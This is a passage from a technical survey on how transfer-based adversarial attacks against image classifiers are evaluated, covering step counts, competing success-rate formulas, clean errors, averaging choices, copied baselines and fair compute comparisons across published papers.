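The standard advice for white-box tests is to add steps until the success rate stops rising. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting success against the number of steps and checking that doubling the steps brings no further gain. It adds that larger budgets generally need more steps and larger step sizes need fewer. Its rule of thumb for white-box attacks on ImageNet, with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 1, is fewer than 1,000 steps.

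*SoK* gives similar advice for transfer attacks but notes that the attacker cannot tell beforehand which number of steps will work best on the target. A researcher can see how the success rate on the target changes with the number of steps, but picking the best number this way uses information that the threat model denies the attacker. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the number of steps on a few networks that are not among the final targets, then keeping it fixed. An attacker could do the same with any downloaded models.

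For an untargeted attack, plotting the success rate from 1 to 100 steps should show whether the attack needs more steps or should stop early. For a targeted attack, the plot needs to extend to at least 300 steps. The main table can then report each attack at its own chosen number of steps, with the ten-step result beside it for comparison with older papers. Some attacks compute several gradients per step, so two attacks with the same number of steps may require different amounts of computation.

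A budget of 16/255 is still necessary for comparison with most published rates, and results at 8/255 deserve equal space. Iterative attacks need a separate run for each budget, so using both doubles their computation. A trained generator needs only a different clipping bound, although the budget used in training also affects its success rate. For GAP, an early generator attack, varying the training budget from 4 to 32 changed the success rate at a test budget of 16 by about 25 points.

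## Counting a successful attack

Papers use several rules to turn the target model's labels for the altered images into a percentage, and many call the result an attack success rate whichever rule they use. The same labels can give 46% under one rule and 34% under another.

### The measures and their formulas

Suppose a test uses $N$ photographs. Let $x_i$ be the $i$th original photograph, $x_i^{adv}$ its altered version and $y_i$ its true label. Let $f$ be the target and $g$ the substitute. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

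The simplest measure is the target's error rate on all the altered images:

$$E=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i^{adv})\neq y_i]$$

Wang and colleagues give this formula as their attack success rate. It sets no condition on the original photograph, so one that the target mislabels without any attack (a clean error) still counts as a success unless the alteration corrects the label.

A stricter success rate counts only photographs that the target first classified correctly:

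$$S=\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]\;\mathbb{1}[f(x_i^{adv})\neq y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]}$$

The transfer rate in the 2016 paper by Kurakin and colleagues has a denominator that depends on the substitute. Let $D$ be the set of photographs that the substitute classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Then

$$R=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i^{adv})\neq y_i]$$

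Other papers report accuracy on the attacked images, $A=1-E$, where $E$ is the error rate on those images. Some also report accuracy on the original photographs, $C$. The attack lowers accuracy by $C-A$. Kurakin's group also used the ratio $A/C$ to compare networks with different values of $C$.

Targeted success requires the label $t_i$ that the attacker chose:

$$P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i^{adv})=t_i]$$

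Mistakes on unaltered photographs hardly affect the targeted success rate, because a classifier with 1,000 labels seldom gives such a photograph the one wrong label that the attacker picked. A targeted attack can also be scored as untargeted. Kurakin's iterative least-likely attack aims at a single label, but its 13% transfer rate counts any wrong label as a success.

### One run, counted several ways

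In an invented run, an attacker alters 1,000 photographs. The target mislabels 200 of them before the attack and 460 after it.

| | Altered image right | Altered image wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 530 | 270 | 800 |
| Original wrong | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

Of the 800 photographs that the target first got right, 760 fooled the substitute, and 265 of those also fool the target.

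| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on all altered images | 460 / 1,000 | 46.0% |
| Success rate on images first classified correctly | 270 / 800 | 33.8% |
| Transfer rate within those 800 images | 265 / 760 | 34.9% |
| Remaining accuracy | 540 / 1,000 | 54.0% |
| Fall in accuracy | 80.0% − 54.0% | 26.0 points |

The attack caused new errors on 27% of the photographs, but accuracy fell by 26 points because the model correctly classified ten photographs it had previously missed. If the attack had been targeted and the target model had given the chosen label to 30 photographs, the targeted success rate would be 3%, and the error rate would still be 46%.

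The 34.9% comes from a stricter measure than Kurakin's, which requires only that the substitute classified the original image correctly. Suppose the attacked versions of 120 of the target's 200 clean errors also fooled the substitute, and the target still mislabels 114 of them. Kurakin's transfer rate would then be (265 + 114) / (760 + 120), or 43.1%, with the whole difference due to images that the target mislabeled even before the attack.

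The error rate and the stricter success rate are linked by

$$E = C\,S + (1-C)\,r$$

where $r$ is the share of clean errors that remain errors after the attack. Here $r$ is 190/200, or 95%. A reader who knows only $E$ and $C$ can still find a lower limit for $S$, because $r$ cannot exceed 1:

$$S \geq \frac{C-A}{C} = \frac{0.80-0.54}{0.80} = 32.5\%$$

This limit is close to the true 33.8% because few of the images misclassified before the attack were classified correctly after it. A paper that reports clean accuracy beside its error rates therefore gives readers most of what they need to work out the success rate. The four counts in the first table would let them calculate it exactly.

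A network can classify altered images more accurately than the originals. When Kurakin's group trained a network on FGSM images, it classified 87.0% of FGSM images correctly at a budget of 16, compared with 76.6% of the originals. The last measure in the table, the drop in accuracy, is therefore −10.4 points. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label, and the network had learned to recover the label from the perturbation, an effect the group calls label leaking. The group recommends testing robustness with one-step attacks that do not use the true label.

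### How the substitute changes the denominator

Kurakin and colleagues published both transfer rates and plain error rates for the same models, attacks and budget, so the two measures can be compared on real data. The table shows attacks from one copy of Inception v3 to another.

| Attack | Error rate on the substitute | Transfer rate to the target | Error rate on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% |
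| I-FGSM | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Iterative least-likely | 100% | 13% | 32% |

FGSM leads I-FGSM by ten points in transfer rate but by only one point in error rate. The least-likely attack's error rate is more than twice its transfer rate. Most of that difference is probably because Inception v3 mislabels about 22% of validation photographs even without an attack.

The gap between FGSM and I-FGSM shrinks partly because their transfer rates have different denominators. If the substitute misclassified about 22% of the clean photographs and still misclassified all of them after each attack, FGSM newly fooled it on roughly 43% of the photographs and I-FGSM on 56%. Multiplying these shares by the transfer rates suggests that I-FGSM fooled both networks slightly more often, on roughly 26% of all photographs compared with 24% for FGSM. The smaller set of photographs on which FGSM newly fooled the substitute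 probably has a higher proportion that are easy to attack, since a weaker attack fools the substitute mainly on those.

The transfer rate suits an attacker who tests every altered image on the substitute and sends the target only those that fool it, while the error rate suits one who alters every available image and sends them all. A paper on the first kind of attacker should also report how many images fool the substitute, because a high transfer rate on a few images may be of little use.

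The comparison also depends on how many of the target's guesses count. Kurakin's group also reported top-5 errors, where an attack succeeds only if the true label is missing from the target's five highest-ranked labels. By this measure, the target's error rate was 28% for FGSM and 17% for I-FGSM. At least for this pair of networks, top-5 errors therefore support the group's preference for single-step attacks better than top-1 errors do.

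### Filtering by every target at once

A researcher can remove clean errors before the attack by keeping only photographs that every target classifies correctly. Li and colleagues did this for TA-Bench and drew their 5,000 photographs from the remainder. Every target then starts at 100% accuracy, so the error rate, the success rate and the fall in accuracy are equal. Filtering by only some of the targets leaves clean errors in the others.

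The filter keeps only photographs that every target classifies correctly, so adding one target can change the attack rate on another. Suppose 800 photographs remain with one target, and a second target classifies 600 of them correctly. The attack fools the first target on 150 of those 600 and on 120 of the other 200. Adding the second target removes those 200 photographs, which lowers the rate on the first target from 33.75% (270 of 800) to 25% (150 of 600).

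| Photographs kept | Number | Fool the first target | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the first target | 800 | 270 | 33.8% |
| Right on both targets | 600 | 150 | 25.0% |

Adding the second target lowers the rate on the first by almost nine points, although the attack and the first target have not changed. The rate drops because, in the invented numbers, photographs that confuse one network are easier to attack on another. The Ozbulak group's results on close runner-up labels suggest that this also happens in practice, but the size of the effect will depend on the networks.

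Li's group chose to report accuracy partly because a reasonable success rate, they argue, often requires every target to classify the originals correctly, which makes it awkward to add a target later. Accuracy needs no new filter, but it is still affected by mistakes on the originals. If a new network mislabels 8% of the 5,000 originals, its accuracy under attack includes those errors, while the older networks started at 100%. To compare them, a reader needs the new network's clean accuracy on the same photographs.

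Another option is to filter the photographs separately for each target, keeping only those it classifies correctly. Adding a network then leaves the earlier rates unchanged. However, the targets are no longer tested on the same photographs, so a difference between their rates may partly reflect a difference between their photographs. This does not matter when comparing attacks on one target. A paper can report rates with separate filtering in its main table and rates on the common set in a second one.

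Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, fine-tune a substitute model and attack versions of it with slightly different weights at each step. Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023), in *LRS*, fine-tune a substitute so that its loss changes less steeply with the image. Both papers describe a random sample of 5,000 validation photographs that all their targets classify correctly, but this description leaves doubt about exactly which photographs each used.

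Two papers report rates for seven older attacks that agree to two decimal places on all eleven networks, even though one lists the basic attack as I-FGSM with a step size of 1 and the other as PGD with a step size of 2. Rates measured on two separate random samples of photographs would almost never agree so closely. The later paper probably reused the earlier figures, and its new attack may have run on different photographs from the baselines. Publishing the photographs' file names and marking which rows come from other papers would show whether this happened.

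### Clean errors in an adversarially trained target

The review by Wang and colleagues shows how errors on clean images can obscure a result. One of its targets, AT, is an adversarially trained network that mislabelled 40.0% of FGSM images, 39.7% of I-FGSM images and 40.6% of MI-FGSM images. MI-FGSM beat I-FGSM by only 0.9 points on AT, compared with 7 to 21 points on the seven normally trained networks other than the substitute.

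The obvious explanation is that AT mislabels nearly 40% of the photographs before any attack, and that these three attacks add very little. This is an inference, because the review gives neither AT's clean error nor its checkpoint. The label "adversarially trained" is not enough to infer the clean error, because reported clean error varies widely among such networks. The robust networks that Awad's group tested mislabelled more than a third of their unaltered photographs, whereas IncRes-v2ens mislabels only 3.5% of the competition images that Wang's group used. A mistake in preparing AT's inputs could also raise its clean error.

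Targeted results support the inference. L2T, an attack that learns which image transformations to combine at each step, produced the chosen label 79.4% of the time on Inception v3 but only 0.2% of the time on AT. Almost every other targeted attack in the review scored between 0% and 0.3% on AT. Under I-FGSM, AT has a higher untargeted error rate than Inception v3 (39.7% versus 17.7%) and so looks easier to fool, but the targeted results place it among the hardest models to attack.

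OPS, which combines image transformations with random perturbations, is an exception. The review gives it a targeted rate of 45.2% on AT, more than double its 19.7% on VGG-16, and rates between 36% and 70% on the other four defences, although the review concludes that all these attacks have limited effectiveness against defences. The rates in the defence columns may count any wrong label, as the review's printed formula does. The review's other targeted results evidently count the chosen label, since rates near zero would make little sense as error rates.

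The table applies the lower limit for $S$ to four untargeted attacks on AT to show how much the missing clean error matters. MEF, which has the highest average rate of the gradient-based attacks in the review, searches for altered images whose neighbours also mislead the substitute.

| Assumed clean error of AT | I-FGSM | FGSM | MI-FGSM | MEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.7% | 40.0% | 40.6% | 47.6% |
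| 20% | 24.6% | 25.0% | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| 30% | 13.9% | 14.3% | 15.1% | 25.1% |
| 38% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 4.2% | 15.5% |

If the network made no errors on clean images, MEF would be about a fifth more successful than I-FGSM, but if it misclassified 38% of them, MEF's lower limit would be more than five times as high. Readers cannot tell from the published figures whether a network resists nearly everything or fails often against every attack.

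The review's randomised-smoothing target, which classifies noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, has the same flat pattern, with 26.8% for FGSM, 26.2% for I-FGSM and 27.4% for MI-FGSM. Clean errors are again a plausible cause. A row headed "no attack" would show whether they explain the pattern for both targets, and it requires only one ordinary classification of each original photograph (or one vote, for the smoothed network).

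### Averaging over targets

An average over targets can include white-box models, which the attack used to compute its gradients. Wang and colleagues average thirteen columns, including one for ResNet-50, the substitute model. The table compares their published means with means recalculated without the white-box columns.

| Attack | Published mean | Mean over unseen models |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.3% | 28.7% |
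| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| VA-I-FGSM | 32.3% | 26.7% |
| Plain ensemble, targeted | 26.2% | 0.3% |
| SVRE ensemble, targeted | 9.6% | 3.9% |

FGSM leads I-FGSM by 2.6 points in the published mean and by 7.0 points on unseen models. The gap is smaller in the published mean because it includes ResNet-50, which I-FGSM fools almost every time and FGSM only about half the time. Including ResNet-50 also reverses the order of FGSM and VA-I-FGSM, a variant that takes larger steps and uses gradients from other classes. VA-I-FGSM leads FGSM by two points in the published mean but trails it by two without ResNet-50.

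The targeted ensembles are a more extreme case. They appear to use the same four convolutional substitutes as the review's untargeted ensembles. The plain ensemble almost always produced the chosen label on three of them, enough to give it a mean of 26.2%, but almost never on the nine models it had not attacked. SVRE, which adjusts for disagreement between the substitutes' gradients, has a much lower published mean but transferred better, though about half of its 3.9% comes from a single defence.

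Two averages can also be nearly equal even when they are calculated differently. The Bayesian-substitute paper by Li and colleagues gives I-FGSM an average of 27.69%, and Wang's 2026 review gives it 27.7%. The Bayesian paper averages over ten unseen networks at a budget of 8, using only photographs that all its targets classify correctly. The review averages over twelve unseen models plus the substitute at a budget of 16, without that filter. Including the substitute's white-box result would raise the Bayesian paper's average to 34.3%, and excluding it would lower the review's to 21.7%.

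Li's group excluded white-box networks when comparing ensembles. They used three of the usual ten targets as substitutes, so the table averages over the other seven. Their own method scores 92.21% on those seven and 91.33% on all ten, but in the text they compare the ten-network figure with the rival ensembles' seven-network averages. The rivals score only 46.58% and 57.52%, so the error barely matters here, but the same mismatch could decide a closer comparison.

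Even a carefully chosen mean can hide which models an attack fools. The review gives the same average, 44.7%, to GI-FGSM, which starts with several large steps to build up momentum, and to PI-FGSM, a patch-wise attack that spreads any excess change to neighbouring pixels. (PI-FGSM is different from the look-ahead method called PI.) Against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, PI-FGSM scored 38.3% and GI-FGSM 16.6%. On the transformer Swin, GI-FGSM scored higher, with 36.3% to PI-FGSM's 20.6%.

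Reporting separate means for normally trained convolutional networks, transformers and defences would preserve that information. It would also prevent the high clean errors of a few defences from adding a nearly constant amount to every attack's overall mean. In the review, AT and the smoothed network together add about five points to the means for FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM.

### Averaging over substitutes

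TA-Bench needs another layer of averaging because it tests each attack with ten substitutes. Write $A_{s\to v}$ for the accuracy that target $v$ keeps on images made with substitute $s$. For each substitute, Li and colleagues compute the average accuracy (AA) over the other models, then average those figures to obtain the AAA:

$$AA(s)=\frac{1}{|V_s|}\sum_{v\in V_s}A_{s\to v}, \qquad AAA=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{s\in M}AA(s)$$

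Here $V_s$ is the set of targets without the substitute itself, and $M$ is the set of substitutes. The benchmark also gives the best and worst AA over substitutes, called BAA and WAA. Its definition does not say whose point of view "best" refers to. From the attacker's side, lower accuracy is better, so

$$BAA=\min_{s\in M} AA(s), \qquad WAA=\max_{s\in M} AA(s)$$

Read from the defender's side, the two labels would swap. Lower values mean a stronger attack either way.

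The AAA is the target accuracy an attacker could expect after picking a substitute at random. For TA-Bench's strong back-end attack, it is 42.42%. Picking Inception v3, the weakest substitute, would leave the targets with 58.62% accuracy, which is the WAA, the worst result for the attacker. The range of results shows how much the choice of substitute matters, but it covers only the substitutes a paper tried. Some attacks, such as SGM, cannot run on certain architectures, so their AAA averages fewer values. Comparing the AAA of two attacks is fair only if both use the same substitutes.

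Like tuning the number of steps on the final targets, the BAA relies on answers that the attacker never sees. Choosing the substitute on separate networks and then reporting its AA on the final targets avoids this problem, and the number of steps can be chosen the same way.

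## Comparing attack rates from different papers

Published untargeted attack rates for one simple test, I-FGSM from ResNet-50 to Inception v3, range from 15.6% to 43.6%. The table lists six rates from five papers. PGD results are counted as I-FGSM because Li and colleagues found in TA-Bench that the two attacks perform similarly, with PGD usually slightly weaker. Budgets and step sizes are on the 0–255 scale. Timm, like torchvision, is a PyTorch collection of trained image models. A dash marks a setting that the comparisons below do not use.

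| Paper | Rate | Budget | Steps | Photographs | Filter | Target weights | Input to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 17.7% | 16 | 10 of 1.6 | 1,000 from the competition | None stated | Not named | Photographs shrunk to 224 by 224 |
| Li and colleagues, Bayesian substitute | 15.60% | 8 | 50 of 1 | 5,000 validation | Right on all eleven networks | torchvision | Official preprocessing |
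| Wu and colleagues | 15.60% | 8 | 50 of 2 | 5,000 validation | Right on all targets | Not named | Official preprocessing |
| Li and colleagues, perturbation decay | 22.14% | 8 | 100 of 1 | 5,000 validation | None stated | timm | 224 by 224, no crop |
| Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) | 28.0% | 8 | 50 | 5,000 validation | Right on four convolutional networks | — | — |
| The same study | 43.6% | 16 | 50 | The same | The same | — | — |

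Two attack rates can differ by about two percentage points even when every setting matches. In *Adversarial Example Soups*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran MI-FGSM from Inception v3 ten times with identical settings on 1,000 photographs. The rate on an adversarially trained Inception v3 ranged from 25.8% to 27.9%, although MI-FGSM has no random steps. They attribute such variation to GPU calculations that are not exactly repeatable and to changes in software libraries. Varying the decay factor from 0.91 to 1.00 gave no wider a range (26.3% to 28.1%), so a small mismatch in that setting hardly matters.

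The choice of photographs also adds error. For two rates near 20%, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.6 percentage points if each paper drew 5,000 photographs, and 2.7 if one drew only 1,000. Most gaps in the table are far larger.

### Three rates at a budget of 8

The Bayesian-substitute and perturbation-decay papers come from the same group and use the same attack, budget, step size and number of photographs, but their attack rates on Inception v3 differ by 6.5 points. The papers also differ in the number of steps, the source of the weights, the preprocessing and perhaps the filter.

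Two of these changes usually shift the rate in a known direction. Extra steps tend to lower I-FGSM's rate on unseen models, so going from 50 to 100 steps probably did not cause the rise. Skipping the official preprocessing raises the rate, but only by 1.6 points on average in TA-Bench.

The missing filter is unlikely to be the cause. I-FGSM fooled the four transformers in the perturbation-decay paper only 3.8% to 5.2% of the time, and ordinary ImageNet classifiers mislabel a larger share of unaltered validation photographs. The researchers must therefore have removed photographs that the models already mislabeled, or not counted those errors as successful attacks, although the paper mentions neither.

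That leaves the weights as the main suspect, and the other targets that both papers tested support this.

| Target | Bayesian-substitute paper | Perturbation-decay paper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 39.22% | 44.98% | +5.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 29.18% | 18.88% | −10.3 |
| Inception v3 | 15.60% | 22.14% | +6.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 35.58% | 49.24% | +13.7 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 27.18% | 47.62% | +20.4 |

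One of the five rates fell by ten points and another rose by twenty. This would be expected if some of the networks were different checkpoints under the same names, whereas a change in the number of steps would probably have moved all five rates in the same direction. It is impossible to tell from the published figures how much of each difference comes from the target's weights and how much from the substitute's.

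Zhao's group measured a rate of 28.0%, which is 12.4 points above the rate in the Bayesian-substitute paper, although both used a budget of 8 and 5,000 filtered photographs. PGD's random start probably doesn't explain the gap, since PGD is usually no stronger than I-FGSM. The filter may explain part of it, because requiring eleven networks to classify a photograph correctly probably leaves easier photographs than requiring four. The rest could come from differences in weights, preprocessing or step size, but the rates alone are not enough to tell which.

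### Nearly equal rates at different budgets

The review allowed twice the budget of the Bayesian-substitute paper, but its rate of 17.7% is close enough to that paper's 15.60% for the difference to be chance. In Zhao's study, doubling the budget added nearly 16 points to PGD's rate on Inception v3. On MobileNet-v2, the order reverses, with Wang and colleagues reporting 33.6% at a budget of 16 and Li and colleagues reporting 37.90% at a budget of 8.

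The schedule of steps may explain some of this. If each of the review's ten steps of 1.6 had a random direction, the root mean square change would be $1.6\sqrt{10}$, or about 5. The other schedule, with 50 random steps of 1 and clipping at 8, would also give about 5. Real gradients are not random, so the actual changes lie somewhere between this extreme and full use of both budgets. Even so, a nominal budget of 16 need not mean a change twice as large as a budget of 8.

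Several other differences work in opposite directions. The competition photographs are easy for classifiers, which probably lowers the review's rate, while counting clean errors raises it slightly. The smaller images and the unnamed weights could raise or lower it. The two rates may be similar only because several large effects cancelled, so their similarity doesn't show that the tests were equivalent.

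### Two rates 26 points apart at a budget of 16

Zhao's group reports a rate of 43.6% on Inception v3 and Wang's group reports 17.7%, although both used the same budget of 16. The number of steps is an obvious possible cause, because PGD ran for 50 steps and the review's I-FGSM for ten. Comparing the two groups' MI-FGSM rates would partly test this, since both ran that attack for ten steps.

| Attack from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | Wang and colleagues | Zhao, Zhang and colleagues | Gap |
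|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM or PGD | 17.7% (10 steps) | 43.6% (50 steps) | 25.9 points |
| MI-FGSM | 37.4% (10 steps) | 55.8% (10 steps) | 18.4 points |

The gap for MI-FGSM is still 18.4 points, so the number of steps cannot be the whole explanation. If the remaining differences affected both attacks equally, they would account for about 18 points of the I-FGSM gap, and the longer schedule for about seven. That assumption is doubtful, because momentum may change how sensitive an attack is to different photographs or weights, so these figures are only a rough guide.

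### Whether gains carry over better than rates

Comparing each attack with I-FGSM in the same paper removes the effect of anything that shifts all the attack rates equally. The two papers by Li's group both test six other attacks, so their results can be used to check how well this works. SI averages gradients over copies of the image at different brightness scales, ILA++ is an intermediate-level attack, and TAIG uses gradients averaged along a path of images. The table gives rates on Inception v3, with the gain over I-FGSM in brackets.

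| Attack | Bayesian-substitute paper | Perturbation-decay paper |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 15.60% | 22.14% |
| TI | 22.21% (+6.6) | 22.72% (+0.6) |
| SI | 27.04% (+11.4) | 36.50% (+14.4) |
| Admix | 23.59% (+8.0) | 31.84% (+9.7) |
| LinBP | 29.98% (+14.4) | 39.40% (+17.3) |
| ILA++ | 41.56% (+26.0) | 50.98% (+28.8) |
| TAIG | 28.52% (+12.9) | 59.32% (+37.2) |

For SI, Admix, LinBP and ILA++, the rates differ by 8 to 9.5 points between the two papers, but the gains differ by less than 3 points. TI and TAIG are exceptions. TI adds 6.6 points in one paper and almost nothing in the other, and TAIG ranks third in one and first in the other.

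Different implementations could explain the differences between papers. TA-Bench describes two ways to run TI, shifting the image or smoothing the gradient, and finds shifting the image more effective. The perturbation-decay paper labels its version of TAIG "TAIG-R", which may not be the version in the earlier paper. It is therefore better to compare gains than raw rates, provided both papers ran the same version of the attack.

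### Converting between measures

Some papers differ only in how they report results, and simple arithmetic removes the difference. For example, TA-Bench reports an average accuracy of 87.79% for I-FGSM from ResNet-50. Because of TA-Bench's filter, subtracting that accuracy from 100% gives the success rate, 12.21%.

The perturbation-decay paper reports an average of 22.36% for the same attack, budget, number of steps and step size. The ten-point gap with TA-Bench comes mostly from the choice of targets. TA-Bench averages over nine networks, and the perturbation-decay paper tested all of them except EfficientNetV2-M. Its mean over those eight alone is 12.9%. If EfficientNetV2-M had been fooled between 5% and 15% of the time, the mean over all nine would be between 12.0% and 13.1%, within a point of TA-Bench. Both tests took their targets from timm, but they differ in preprocessing and probably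 in their photographs.

This conversion needs the rate for each target. A bare average over one list of networks cannot become an average over another.

An error rate $E$ on unfiltered photographs needs the target's clean accuracy $C$ as well. The lower limit for the success rate $S$ from the previous section has an upper counterpart, which holds if the attack happens to correct every clean error:

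$$\frac{E-(1-C)}{C} \;\leq\; S \;\leq\; \frac{E}{C}$$

Wang and colleagues do not report a clean accuracy for Inception v3, but Sharma's group measured a clean error of 3.1% on the competition photographs. With that figure, the review's 17.7% corresponds to a success rate between 15.1% and 18.3%. If the smaller images or different weights raised the clean error to 10%, the range would widen to 8.6% to 19.7%.

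A transfer rate that counts only images that fooled the substitute can also be converted in the common case where the attack fools the substitute on every image. Li and colleagues kept only photographs that ResNet-50 and all the targets classified correctly, and I-FGSM then fooled ResNet-50 on all 5,000. The restricted count would include every photograph, so the transfer rate would also be 15.60%. When the white-box rate is below 100%, the two measures can differ.

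An attack rate at a budget of 8 can't be converted into one at 16 without running the attack again, because the increase varies with the attack and the model. In Zhao's study, doubling the budget multiplied PGD's rate by 1.56 on Inception v3, 1.48 on DenseNet-121 and 1.67 on ViT-B. For the generator attack CDA, the factor on Inception v3 was 2.84. Multiplying the Bayesian-substitute paper's 15.60% by 1.56 predicts 24.3% at a budget of 16, and adding PGD's gain in percentage points predicts 31.2%, but the review reports 17.7%.

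### When a paper copies its baselines

The two 15.60% rates in the first table are probably the same measurement, because Wu and colleagues appear to have reused seven baseline rows from the Bayesian-substitute paper, although they do not say so.

The settings listed with the copied rows may also not be the ones that produced them. A reader who treated the rows as independent results would conclude that neither the random start nor the step size matters. Wu's printed algorithm divides the budget by the number of steps, which implies another step size, 0.16.

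The more important issue with the copying is that the newer table leaves out some results. The rates below are averages over the same ten target architectures. LRS-F is the strongest version of Wu's method, and LGV fine-tunes the substitute at a high learning rate and collects several models during the fine-tuning.

| Attack | Li's table | Wu's table |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, or PGD in Wu's table | 27.69% | 27.69% |
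| ILA++ | 62.89% | 62.89% |
| LRS-F | — | 69.91% |
| LGV | 72.28% | Left out |
| Bayesian substitute | 91.33% | Left out |

Wu's group concludes that LRS-F beats all the state-of-the-art attacks it is compared with by at least 7.02 points. Including the two best attacks from the older table, LGV and the Bayesian method, would have changed that conclusion. They are also the most similar to LRS, because all three fine-tune the substitute, while the seven attacks whose rates the group copied use it unchanged. Wu's paper describes both methods in its review of earlier work, so the group knew of them.

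LGV's lead of 2.4 points over LRS-F is too small to show which is better, because the tests used different photographs and possibly different steps. LRS-F also has the higher rate on four of the ten targets, including Inception v3 (50.10% against 45.76%). Differences in photographs and steps are much less likely to explain the Bayesian method's lead of 21.4 points. LRS arguably deserves a separate comparison because it attacks a single model rather than many, but the paper does not give this as its reason for leaving the two methods out.

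A paper can properly copy attack rates from another paper if it says so and matches the settings. Li and colleagues copied results for Gubri and colleagues' method from its original paper, which used a budget of 4. They stated that the figures were copied, and they reran their own attack under Gubri's settings. On DenseNet-121, their attack scored 80.32% and Gubri's scored 61.49%, a lead of 18.8 points. If they had instead used the 98.02% from their main test, which had a budget of 8, the lead would have looked like 36.5 points.

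### A procedure for reading a results table

Before comparing two numbers, a reader can go through the settings in this order, starting with those that rule out a comparison altogether.

1. Origin: find out whether the authors ran each row themselves. If a row matches an older paper to the last decimal, use the older paper's settings for it.
2. Goal and budget: both attacks must be untargeted or both targeted, with the same norm and budget. If a paper omits one of these, look in its released code. If the code does not settle the matter, leave the number out.
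3. Models: the substitute and the target must match in architecture and weights. If a paper names only the architecture, even a gap of ten or twenty points may come from the weights.
4. Steps: the number and size of steps should match, unless both papers show that the attack had stopped improving. If only the step size is missing, the algorithm may define it, but check that against the text.
5. Photographs and scoring: use the same photographs where possible, and convert both rates to the same measure. If the clean accuracy is missing, try several plausible values and see whether the conclusion changes.
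6. Preprocessing: the target should receive its input in the same way. If a paper does not describe this, do not read anything into a gap of one or two points.
7. Averages: recompute them over the targets that both papers share, without the substitute. If a paper gives only the average, compare it only with an average over the same list.

If a setting in steps 3 to 6 still differs between the papers, the reader can compare each attack's gain over a baseline that both papers ran, but the result is only suggestive. A firmer answer requires running both attacks under the same conditions.

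Rerunning the baseline can also help identify a setting that a paper doesn't report. Ten steps of I-FGSM on 1,000 photographs take only 10,000 gradient evaluations (each a forward and a backward pass through the substitute), so one can try each likely set of weights and see which reproduces the published rates. The rates have to match on several targets, because a match on one can be a coincidence, as it was for the review's 17.7% and the Bayesian-substitute paper's 15.60%.

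## Testing whether a new attack beats older ones

Papers that propose a new attack usually report that it beats older ones. This claim is convincing only if the comparison includes the best earlier attacks of the same kind, every attack uses the same number of gradient evaluations, and nobody chooses settings based on success against the final targets. When several groups re-ran published attacks under some of these conditions, a number of the reported gains shrank or disappeared.

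### Rivals of the same kind

Zhao and colleagues sort attacks by the part of the procedure that each original paper claims to improve: the gradient update, the input image, the loss, the substitute model, or a separately trained generator. Two attacks that change the input image are alternatives, so it is useful to know which is better. But an attack that changes the input image can usually be combined with one that changes the substitute model, so showing that one is stronger does not make the other redundant.

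Papers often omit the most relevant comparison. DI and TI both alter the input, but the paper that introduced TI did not compare it directly with DI, and TI did consistently worse in the group's re-test. The group considers only about half of the earlier comparisons fair. Wang and colleagues point out that a new input transformation can also look good when it is compared with attacks that only change the gradient update. Input transformations often transfer better, so these attacks are easy to beat.

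Papers sometimes put the same attack in different categories. Variance tuning (VT) computes gradients at randomly perturbed copies of the image. Li and colleagues class it in TA-Bench as a change to the gradient computation, Wang and colleagues list it with momentum methods, and Zhao and colleagues treat it as an input augmentation like DI. LGV counts as substitute training in TA-Bench but as an ensemble attack in the 2026 review. A new attack therefore needs to be compared with any older attack that affects the gradient in a similar way, regardless of category.

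### Equal gradient evaluations

An attack that takes $T$ steps and computes $m$ gradients at each step requires $Tm$ gradient evaluations per photograph. Ten steps of MI-FGSM require 10. According to Li and colleagues, VT makes 20 backward passes at every step, so ten steps require 200. Comparing the two attacks at ten steps each therefore gives VT twenty times as much computation.

VT shows how the extra computation can be mistaken for a new idea. The method measures how the average gradient around the image differs from the gradient at the image itself, then adds this difference as a correction. With $n$ random disturbances $u_i$, and in the form that Wang and colleagues print, the corrected gradient is

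$$\nabla J(x) + \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla J(x+u_i) - \nabla J(x)\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla J(x+u_i)$$

The gradient at the image cancels, leaving a plain average of the gradients at noisy copies. If the correction comes from the previous step instead, the terms do not cancel exactly, but they come close because the image changes little between steps.

Averaging alone could well improve transfer. Part of each gradient reflects fine details of the substitute that change over short distances. If that part varies independently between copies, averaging the gradients from 20 copies shrinks it by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. Averaging preserves trends that hold across the whole neighbourhood of the image, which are more likely to exist in the target too.

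Li and colleagues tested this directly in TA-Bench with VT and two other computationally heavy attacks, interaction reduction (IR) and TAIG. IR adds a loss term that discourages different parts of the perturbation from depending on one another. TAIG uses integrated gradients, which average gradients along a path of images. For each attack, they built a baseline that kept its random changes to the input and its number of backward passes but dropped the idea the original paper emphasised.

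| Attack | What its baseline averages over |
|---|---|
| VT | Copies with uniform random noise |
| IR | Copies with randomly dropped patches of the perturbation |
| TAIG | Copies with scaled brightness and random noise |

All three baselines were stronger than the attacks they imitated, leaving the targets with lower average accuracy. The result was the same under an $\ell_2$ budget. The group concludes that augmentation and averaging may be the most effective part of these methods, rather than the mechanism their papers credit. The three attacks still beat one that needs less compute, such as I-FGSM, but the test gives no evidence that the additional mechanism helps.

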